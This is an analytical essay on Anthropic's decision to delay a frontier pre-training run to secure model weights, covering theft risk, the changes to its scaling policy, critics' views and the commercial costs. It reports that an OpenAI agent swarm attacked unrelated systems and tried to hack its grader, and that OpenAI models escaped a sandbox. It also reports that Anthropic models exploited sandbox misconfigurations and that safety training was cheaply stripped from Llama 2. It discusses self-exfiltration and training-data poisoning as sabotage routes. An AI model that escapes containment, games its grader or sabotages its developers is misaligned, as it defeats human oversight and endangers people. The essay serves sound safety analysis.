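### Why protection would come first

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice for months. Even then it can do very little, because it can't switch off a copy on someone else's machines the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. Much of computer security consists of catching intruders quickly and limiting the damage, but catching one even an hour after the weights have been copied out is too late.

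The thief also gets the result of the whole training run by breaking in. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. One or two servers with eight AI chips each can hold a trillion weights in memory. A thief with two servers could serve only a few users, and the model would fall behind as other companies released better ones. But a few users are enough if they want to build a weapon or break into a power company.

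A stolen copy also comes without most of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the ASL-3 protections on its most capable models. They include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against weight theft. All of these except the theft controls work only while Anthropic is running the model.

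The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which can be undone cheaply. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, using one graphics chip and less than $200. A thief who stole a checkpoint during pre-training could skip this step, because a base model has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

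The best argument against delaying the start is that, although a run produces checkpoints from its first days, the early ones are poor, so Anthropic could have started on time and finished the security work while there was little worth stealing. There are three replies to this argument. An intruder who gets in during the weak period can stay hidden and wait for a better checkpoint. Engineers would have to change permissions and network rules during the run, and a mistake could crash it. And if the security work ran late, managers would have to choose between halting a very expensive run and continuing unprotected, and they would have a strong incentive to continue.

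These replies justify some delay, but how much depends on how long the work takes and how bad the existing defences are, and Anthropic has published neither. The Next Web reports that Anthropic pledged in 2023 never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and dropped that commitment in February 2026.

### What protecting the weights involves

The simplest measure is to let fewer people and programs reach the weights. A company can replace standing access with access that lasts a few hours, granted only when someone needs it and a second person approves. Automated accounts need the same limits, since an attacker who takes over a forgotten maintenance script gets whatever access the script had.

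Companies can also limit how much data leaves the cluster, which works unusually well for weights because the files are so large. At one gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send. If a company caps outbound traffic at ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, and its security staff have that long to spot it. A thief could cut the time to under five days by storing each weight less precisely, in four bits instead of sixteen, but this would make the model somewhat worse.

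Companies can go further by isolating the cluster. A cluster with no outside connection is very hard to steal from remotely, but also hard to work in. Researchers have to bring in data and code and take out results, and a model that serves customers has to be connected to them somehow. Companies therefore tend to isolate parts of their systems and guard the connections to those parts.

None of this stops an employee whose job requires access to the weights. Companies guard against insiders by vetting staff, splitting up sensitive tasks and having people review logs. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour. The insiders it wants to monitor include AI models.

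However, Anthropic doesn't own every machine that holds its weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that weights are no safer than the companies that provide the computing power, and that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand a corporate espionage team at one of those companies. If that is right, a month of work on Anthropic's own systems would leave a large gap unless the company spent part of the month getting its providers to improve theirs.

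### RAND's security levels and Anthropic's goals

The best-known public benchmark for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues that RAND, an American research institute, published in May 2024. It lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it would probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
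|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

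Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was not yet achievable, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The attackers' budgets are probably out of date, since AI agents can now do some of the work that the attackers' staff would have done.

Under its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to its roadmap. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, "most attackers" included criminal gangs and corporate espionage teams, but not the most sophisticated state hackers or employees who had access to the weights or could request it. The standard is roughly RAND's level 3, except that it does not cover the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic also says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot guarantee how effective they will be against future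 attackers.

Anthropic's goals go beyond ASL-3 because it expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. The main goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It also has two research projects: a mock-up of a highly secure research environment, and "provable inference", which presumably means proving that a server's output came from the model it was supposed to run. That would make it harder to smuggle out weights disguised as ordinary answers.

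When Anthropic prioritised the general hardening over these projects on 5 May, it expected to make significant progress on the hardening within a few months, but not to finish it. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

The dates in the roadmap are a fairly good reason to slow down. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it doesn't name the general hardening among them, and the deadline for that work is months later. The models most worth stealing could therefore exist before the defences are finished. Anthropic can narrow the gap by doing the security work faster or by training later, and moving people from training to security does a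 bit of both.

### Pacing within a company and across the industry

The delay was an example of what Anthropic calls pacing within a company. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished this from pacing across the field, which means setting up processes to stop companies from racing each other to the bottom. Unlike pacing within a company, pacing across the field requires governments and competitors to cooperate, and Anthropic said it should be "legible and verifiable".

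That September, Amodei (2026) made the fuller argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to believe that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

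His other concern was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believed that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

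Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices, training processes and finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

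The delay may have happened months before the essay, so the essay can't be taken as its explanation. But the delay passes Amodei's 2023 test fairly well, because the company knew what it wanted the time for. Weight security also matters to his broader plan, which is for American companies to slow down without losing their lead. A rival state that can steal the leader's weights can quickly wipe out much of that lead. Slowing down with poor security could even help the thief, who would have longer to use a stolen model before a better one came along.

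Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators by itself but would do the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. The delay fits that reading if Anthropic is willing to give up weeks on its own for a specific job but wants other companies to join it before giving up more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

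### Safety or trade secrets?

A company with no interest in safety would also guard its weights, since they are among the most valuable things it owns. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic gave protecting its intellectual property as a second purpose of the delay. So the delay may show only that Anthropic protects its property.

The best reply is that if better defences keep a dangerous model away from criminals, the public is safer whether Anthropic was thinking of the public or of its revenue. The mention of intellectual property is also weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic was writing for investors, who want to hear that it protects its assets. Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

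Still, the two motives would lead a company to different amounts of security. A business loses sales if a competitor steals its model. It loses much less if a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist group steals the model and uses it quietly, though the harm to everyone else could be far greater. A company that cared only about profit would therefore stop spending on security too early. One would need to know which attackers Anthropic was trying to stop, and whether it did more than its commercial interest required, to tell which motive was at work. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously, but without those details it is weak evidence of what the company would do when safety and profit conflict.

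### A model that misbehaves in its developer's own hands

A model can do harm without being stolen, and even a perfectly guarded cluster could contain a model that deceives its developers. Neither of the concerns in Amodei's September essay is about theft, and Claude reached outside systems in July while running in tests that Anthropic had arranged.

Anthropic's best reply is that security against theft also helps contain its own models. In August Anthropic wrote that, besides theft, it now had to guard against its models hacking out of its systems. Blocked outbound traffic and narrow permissions hinder a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, much as they hinder a human thief. As long as the only copies are on machines the company controls, it can shut down a misbehaving model.

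The reply covers only part of the problem. In the February report, Anthropic names eight pathways by which a model could raise the risk of catastrophe by sabotaging the company or others. Weight security applies most directly to one, in which the model copies itself out and operates independently. It may help with another, in which a model keeps running inside the company without permission. It does little to stop a model from deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data, because a model can do all of these with access its developers gave it.

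Sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models are tested, can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped one through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. But it did find models exploiting mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its own models to look for such weaknesses.

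Security work therefore allows more time to deal with a misaligned model but does not make the model better aligned. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it gave alignment as a second reason for the later postponement that Rojas reported.

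## The critics' case: a choice that binds no one

Anthropic's published policies do not appear to have required the delay. Until 24 February 2026, the company had a written rule for stopping training when its security was too weak. It then replaced the rule with plans and a few narrow promises. Critics argue that this leaves the company as free to go ahead with training as to delay it.

### The old rule on training

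Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) linked safeguards to capability thresholds. Once Anthropic could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it had to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard. A much higher threshold, the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically, required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic had not yet defined that standard in detail, but it was supposed to stop theft by states.

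Under the rule on training, if tests showed that model A needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures of equal strength, such as keeping A's weights on an isolated network. If it had no adequate measures, it would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would monitor the effective compute of any model B in pre-training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. If B's effective compute reached A's, Anthropic would pause B's training until it had ASL-3 security in place and had established that this was enough for B.

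Under this rule, Anthropic could start B's run on time and stop it partway. Delaying the start, as it did, is more cautious because it protects even the early checkpoints. But the rule probably would not have applied to the delayed model anyway, since Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The rule would clearly have applied only to a delay before then or to a model near the higher thresholds.

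Anthropic had also reserved the right, in a footnote, to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and was seriously endangering the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and conclude that the later footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and did so in February 2026.

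### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the old rule when it took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, is a "voluntary framework" with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it "cannot commit" to doing on its own. The second list now includes security against state hackers, roughly RAND's level 4.

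An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
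| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The definition of "highly capable" is demanding. Either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one.

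The disclosed delay fits none of these situations well. If it happened in spring, Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold, because it was still warning investors in November that it might do so "imminently". If it happened in autumn, OpenAI was a close rival, and it would have been hard to find strong evidence that every competitor had its risks under control.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noticed that the table leaves out the situation he thinks most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. He presumes that Anthropic would then continue if it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better.

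One sentence outside the table does fit the delay, because in it Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic added language to this effect on 2 April, after readers asked for clarification, and explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. The security drive also began in early April. That may be a coincidence, but managers who were considering a delay would have had a reason to want this freedom stated in writing.

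### Why Anthropic dropped the rule

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. He also said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

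The policy contains a fuller version of Kaplan's argument. If one company pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Kaplan's argument is weaker for weight theft than for most other dangers. If Anthropic secures its weights, nobody can use a stolen copy of that model to build a weapon, whatever other companies do. The argument still has some force, because a thief who can't steal Anthropic's model may be able to steal a similar one from a less careful company. But the substitute is less useful when Anthropic's model is clearly the best, which is also when Anthropic can most easily wait.

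Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it mainly by arguing that the old rule distorted the company's judgement. As Williams and Freund summarise the argument, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. He also thought the old security goals for the highest thresholds could not be met in the time available. And he doubted that stopping alone would persuade anyone, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then might just look alarmist.

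There is some evidence for the incentive problem. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. If the judgement was already this uncertain, the company would have been far more tempted to judge a model below the next threshold, where it might have had to stop.

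The delay slightly supports Karnofsky's case. Anthropic could delay a training run because it wanted better security, apparently without first declaring that a model had become dangerous. If its policy had tied delays to thresholds, outsiders would have read the same decision as an admission that a model was dangerous.

Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic will presumably be the judge of its own "strong argument", and that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough. He also suspects that, to avoid breaking new state laws on AI safety, Anthropic is calling its roadmap items goals rather than commitments.

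Mowshowitz's most practical complaint is that Anthropic no longer has to prepare for a pause. The old policy required it to develop procedures for pausing training and run exercises to make sure they worked. He worried that without those requirements, Anthropic might not even consider pausing. The delay is good evidence against that worry, at least for postponing a run. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could stop a huge run partway through, which takes more preparation.

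Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and later accepted most of it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they thought the old promise had made going ahead without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. That added risk to its reputation is probably the most important thing the critics have lost. If Anthropic had broken the old rule, outsiders could have identified the sentence it violated. Now it may break no published promise even if it starts its next run with security it privately thinks inadequate.

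### The old rule would soon have become expensive

The threshold Anthropic told investors it might imminently reach is close to the one for which it had once promised ASL-4 security. Version 2.2 of its policy set that earlier threshold at one year of progress equal to two average years between 2018 and 2024, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that policy were still in force, Anthropic would now have to build defences that could stop states, halt the training of its best models, or publicly invoke the footnote. It would probably have had to halt training or invoke the footnote, because it already doubted that it could isolate its networks soon enough.

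Under the current policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review, but none of these commitments requires it to stop training.

Anthropic also narrowed the threshold in July. The company no longer counts it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. It reasons that progress in that case might well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. This is a sensible definition of runaway progress but a worse one for security, since a model that can do so much research would be well worth stealing even if overall progress were steady.

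This is the best evidence for the critics. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it several months before the burden was likely to become very heavy. Karnofsky replies that keeping it would have been a mistake, and he may be right, but then a company's promise about its own conduct is only as reliable as its continuing belief that the promise is wise. Anthropic also delayed training because it believed that was wise, and it never had to promise anything.

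### No promise about the next run

The disclosure doesn't commit Anthropic to anything either. Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about the facts, and the statement that Anthropic once delayed a training run would remain true even if it began the next one with weak security. The warning that safety measures may slow the company down is also not binding, because it only describes what could happen and leaves the decision to management.

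But a risk factor is an odd place to expect a promise. Lawyers write that section to protect the company, and a pledge to delay future runs would give shareholders something to sue over. Anthropic could make such a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which once contained one. The complaint is therefore a fair warning against reading the disclosure as a policy, but a weak criticism of the prospectus.

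Anthropic's later conduct is more informative. Ortutay reported that Amodei said Anthropic had postponed its next run to January to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. This was probably a separate delay from the one in the filing. If so, Anthropic has held back pre-training at least twice without being obliged to, which makes it more likely to do so again.

But the second postponement has the same weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic's managers decide what counts as satisfactory. If they start the run in January, outsiders will not know whether the security work succeeded or the managers lost patience, unless Anthropic publishes the standard it was trying to meet.

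### One-off decisions and predictable pacing

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a broader criticism on 2 September, almost eight weeks before the filing. He was discussing the summer's training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, not the delay disclosed in the filing. He told Nolan that the changes of pace were "a good first step", but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He also said companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

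By these standards, the delay does badly on pacing but well on the use of time. Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted it from the company's policies, and nobody can easily verify it, because the accounts of the filing give no date or model. It also affected only one company. But Anthropic delayed the run to build a preventative control, which is what Adler said the pauses still lacked. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon, also quoted by Nolan, had asked companies to slow down "proactively" next time, before a model escaped control. The delay may have been proactive in this sense, since it was meant to prevent theft, unless an attempted theft prompted it.

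A company, not just a government, can set a predictable rule. After its own incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then built a monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. According to Nolan, the system is designed to pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI can change the system or switch it off, so it isn't strongly binding, but it takes the decision away from a manager under pressure to meet a deadline. A similar rule for weight security could stop the software from starting a pre-training run until the security team has confirmed a fixed list of protections.

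A company that announces exactly which weakness would make it stop also tells attackers which weakness to look for, and a fixed list soon goes out of date. Those are reasons to keep some details confidential and revise the list often, but they don't justify having no public rule.

### What Mowshowitz found missing from the prospectus

Mowshowitz complained in his close reading of the filing that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

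The complaint about danger needs some qualification, because several news organisations found the warnings alarming enough for their headlines, and few companies raise the possibility of human extinction when selling shares. But Mowshowitz was comparing the document with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere, and by that standard a brief mention among more than 90 pages of risks is mild. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was for AI to improve itself, and that the company expected to lose to competitors if it failed to achieve this. Amodei had given this process, recursive self-improvement, as a main reason for slowing down.

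Unlike the other critics, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to give up for safety. If he is right, the company is prepared to give up more than it told its new shareholders, and the delay is an example. That reflects well on Anthropic's intentions but could make them harder to act on, because shareholders who bought into an apparently normal company have more reason to object to such sacrifices.

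Investors may not have much power to object, however. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protects a decision to delay from impatient investors, but it also leaves little inside the company to stop the founders if they decide not to delay.

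Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone fits the company's public caution in the preceding months. On 5 June it called for a coordinated slowdown but stopped short of a unilateral pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. If the delay happened in spring, Anthropic held back one of its own training runs at about the time it was declining to say it would stop alone. The postponement announced on 30 November, a month after Mowshowitz wrote, was another unilateral step. His conclusion now looks too strong for delays of weeks, but nothing since has contradicted it for a slowdown of a year or two.

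### Does a voluntary delay weaken the case for rules?

An opponent of regulation could cite the delay as proof that companies will do the right thing without being forced. The delay does refute the most cynical prediction, that no AI company would ever hold back a frontier model unless forced. Anthropic held one back when its own policy probably didn't require it to, and by waiting before training started, it was more careful than its old rule required.

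But the public learns only of the delays that companies disclose, not of those that managers considered and rejected, so one example is weak evidence of how often a company acts when it should. This delay was also relatively easy. It lasted weeks, other work could continue, and the company was protecting an asset it would have wanted to protect anyway. A binding rule makes the most difference when safety requires a large sacrifice from the company and the benefit goes to other people.

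A rule also has to cover the least careful developer, and Anthropic's conduct doesn't show what that developer would do. If anything, the delay makes regulation look more practical. Anthropic postponed a frontier run by more than a month and still completed the largest IPO on record, which counts against companies' frequent objection that mandatory limits on training would be ruinous.

Amodei evidently doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. In November he called for the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", Ortutay reported. His proposal is close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would be law and would apply to everyone. It is consistent with Kaplan's argument, since binding competitors too would remove the reason he gave for dropping the rule.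 It also partly answers Williams and Freund, who had argued that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action was the real problem.

Until such a law exists, Anthropic could bind itself more tightly with little added burden. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A similar rule for training would require the board to confirm, before each frontier run, that the weights will be adequately protected from the first checkpoint. The directors could still approve a run with weak security, but they would have to do so knowingly and under their own names.

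## The commercial reading: a cost to investors or a selling point

Anthropic disclosed the delay while warning investors that caution can cost money. In the same prospectus, it wrote that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. Both could be true, since a company can lose sales this quarter but gain trust that leads to more sales later. If delays mainly cost money, shareholders will want fewer of them, but if caution attracts customers, commercial interest alone would be enough reason for Anthropic to keep delaying.

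### The warnings to shareholders

Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth and results, EconoTimes reported. Customers tend to want the best model available, and many can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. If a company's new model is a month late, it has to sell its old one for another month, perhaps against a rival's new one.

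Anthropic also warns investors about its board's duties. The company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law allows to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says it must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. EconoTimes reports a further warning that these duties may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of the Class A shares, the kind the public can buy.

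The duty gives directors a stronger answer to shareholders who complain that a delay cost them money. But it doesn't specify how much each interest counts, so it permits a delay without requiring one. The board hardly needed the duty in this case, since protecting the model weights also protects profits.

Shareholders who object to a delay can do little except sell, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But the founders and directors also face commercial pressure. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure.

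### What a month of revenue is worth

When the filing appeared, Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the second quarter. The amended filing raised both figures slightly. Rijo gives revenue of $16,956 million, up 46.7% from $11,555 million in the second quarter. According to the prospectus, more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months.

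A simple calculation, for illustration only, shows roughly the most that a month's delay could cost in one quarter. Growth of 46.7% a quarter is about 13.6% a month, compounded. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. If the delay had moved the whole revenue path back by one month, fourth-quarter revenue would be $24.9 billion divided by 1.136, or $21.9 billion, which is about $3.0 billion (12%) less.

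The growth rate is at least realistic for the start of the quarter. *Anthropic延迟AI模型训练 安全优先ANT股仍看好* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion, or about 14%, in a month.

The actual loss was probably much smaller than $3.0 billion, because the calculation assumes that everything Anthropic sells would be a month late. A late pre-training run postpones only the products built on that base model. Anthropic could meanwhile keep improving and selling its other models, signing customers and adding computing capacity. Rijo reports net revenue retention of roughly 900%, which implies that customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that growth came from better models, but some must have come from customers finding more uses for Claude.

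The 80% figure also makes Anthropic look more dependent on new base models than it is, because several versions can share one base and customers often switch to the newest version out of habit. If that version had arrived a month late, most would have kept paying for the old one, and might even have paid more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and price cuts introduced with new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

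A delayed training run can also free up chips. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. This was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. If the company used the waiting cluster to serve customers, it could have rented less of the expensive capacity or sold more access to Claude. The saving would be partial, because a training cluster isn't ideal for serving customers.

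Any lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, $3.0 billion of sales produces about $450 million in profit. The actual loss would be higher than that, because the company has to pay for training and research however much it sells. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so even the full $3.0 billion would have been about 2% of its liquidity.

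The limit applies only to one quarter and a delay of exactly one month, but the actual delay was longer. Any lost time that Anthropic didn't make up would also reduce revenue in later quarters. Customers who left for a competitor during the wait might not come back, which would permanently lower Anthropic's growth rather than delay it by a month. A month also matters more when competitors are close than when one company is well ahead.

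Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but the delay is a poor explanation. A model whose training run was due to start in early April would have had little time on sale before the quarter ended on 30 September, even without a delay. An autumn delay would have come too late to affect third-quarter sales. Only a delay before April could have affected them much.

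Mowshowitz gives other reasons for the slowdown. He writes that customers disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also cites problems with Fable's data retention policy and claims by some people that demand usually dips in the third quarter. He doesn't mention a late training run.

### What a month of capability is worth

The same kind of calculation works for capability. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly about software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, one month multiplies the time horizon by 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.21, so the time horizon of a competitor that keeps to its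 schedule for that month grows by about 21%.

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of about 27 hours on a new, harder task set. On this trend, a company one month behind would have a model that handles tasks of about 22 hours. The table gives both illustrations for a one-month delay and for the likely range of five to eight weeks.

| Time lost | Fourth-quarter revenue if all sales slipped | Revenue lost | Time horizon, if 27 hours on schedule |
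|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.9 billion | None | 27 hours |
| One month | $21.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 22.3 hours |
| Five weeks | $21.5 billion | $3.4 billion | 21.6 hours |
| Eight weeks | $19.7 billion | $5.2 billion | 18.9 hours |

The capability figures are also upper limits, because METR's trend combines progress in pre-training, RL and the software around the models, and Anthropic delayed only a pre-training run. Better base models make later training more productive, so the loss could still be a large share of the 21%.

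Customers also get new capabilities in jumps. If Anthropic releases a model a month late, they keep using the old one for another month and then get the whole improvement at once. Someone who mostly asks Claude to fix small bugs may hardly notice the wait. A company that wants an agent to work alone for a full day would notice it more, and so would Anthropic's own researchers. Because the researchers use the models to build the next ones, a delay in one could slow down its successors.

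### Caution as a selling point

Enterprises have good reason to care about a supplier's security because they send Claude source code, contracts and customer records, and a leak could get them in trouble with their own customers and regulators. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, according to Rijo, and about 250 each brought in more than $10 million. Buyers that large have the resources to inspect a supplier before they sign.

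Some security measures protect both model weights and customers' data, though protecting the weights does not directly protect the data. In its spring security drive, Anthropic reduced standing access to systems that held either. If the delay was part of that drive, customers got some benefit from the work, whether or not they had heard of the delayed run.

But the delay couldn't attract customers who didn't know about it, and Anthropic seems not to have mentioned it publicly before October. Until then, it could have helped the business only by making a theft less likely, though that may have been worth a lot. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic warned investors that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away, and that its insurance might not cover the losses.

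The delay is like an insurance premium. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion, according to an EconoTimes headline. If, for illustration, a theft of weights would destroy a fifth of that value, or $295 billion, then a delay that cost the full $3.0 billion would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such a theft by about one percentage point. Nobody outside the company knows the actual loss or the actual reduction in risk, but shareholders could reasonably want the delay even if they cared nothing about safety.

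Months before the filing, Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, argued more broadly that leading AI companies struggle to earn back what they spend on training. Open-source developers, mostly in China, copy their models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's output. Stratechery argued that the leading companies need direct relationships with users and data from real use to escape this problem, and that Anthropic has pursued both, giving safety as its reason.

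Stratechery's best example is the data retention policy. With Fable, Anthropic announced that it would keep data from all use for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had included zero data retention. The company said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. Stratechery expects Anthropic to train on the data eventually if customers accept the policy.

On this view, the strategy works so well because Anthropic's staff sincerely believe the safety reasons behind it. Researchers can build a very powerful technology and feel they are acting responsibly, and the business benefits from decisions they already support. OpenAI, by contrast, spent years fighting over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company, and lost many people to Anthropic. Stratechery compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users and is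 often right. It admires how Anthropic's beliefs align with its business interests but also fears this, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

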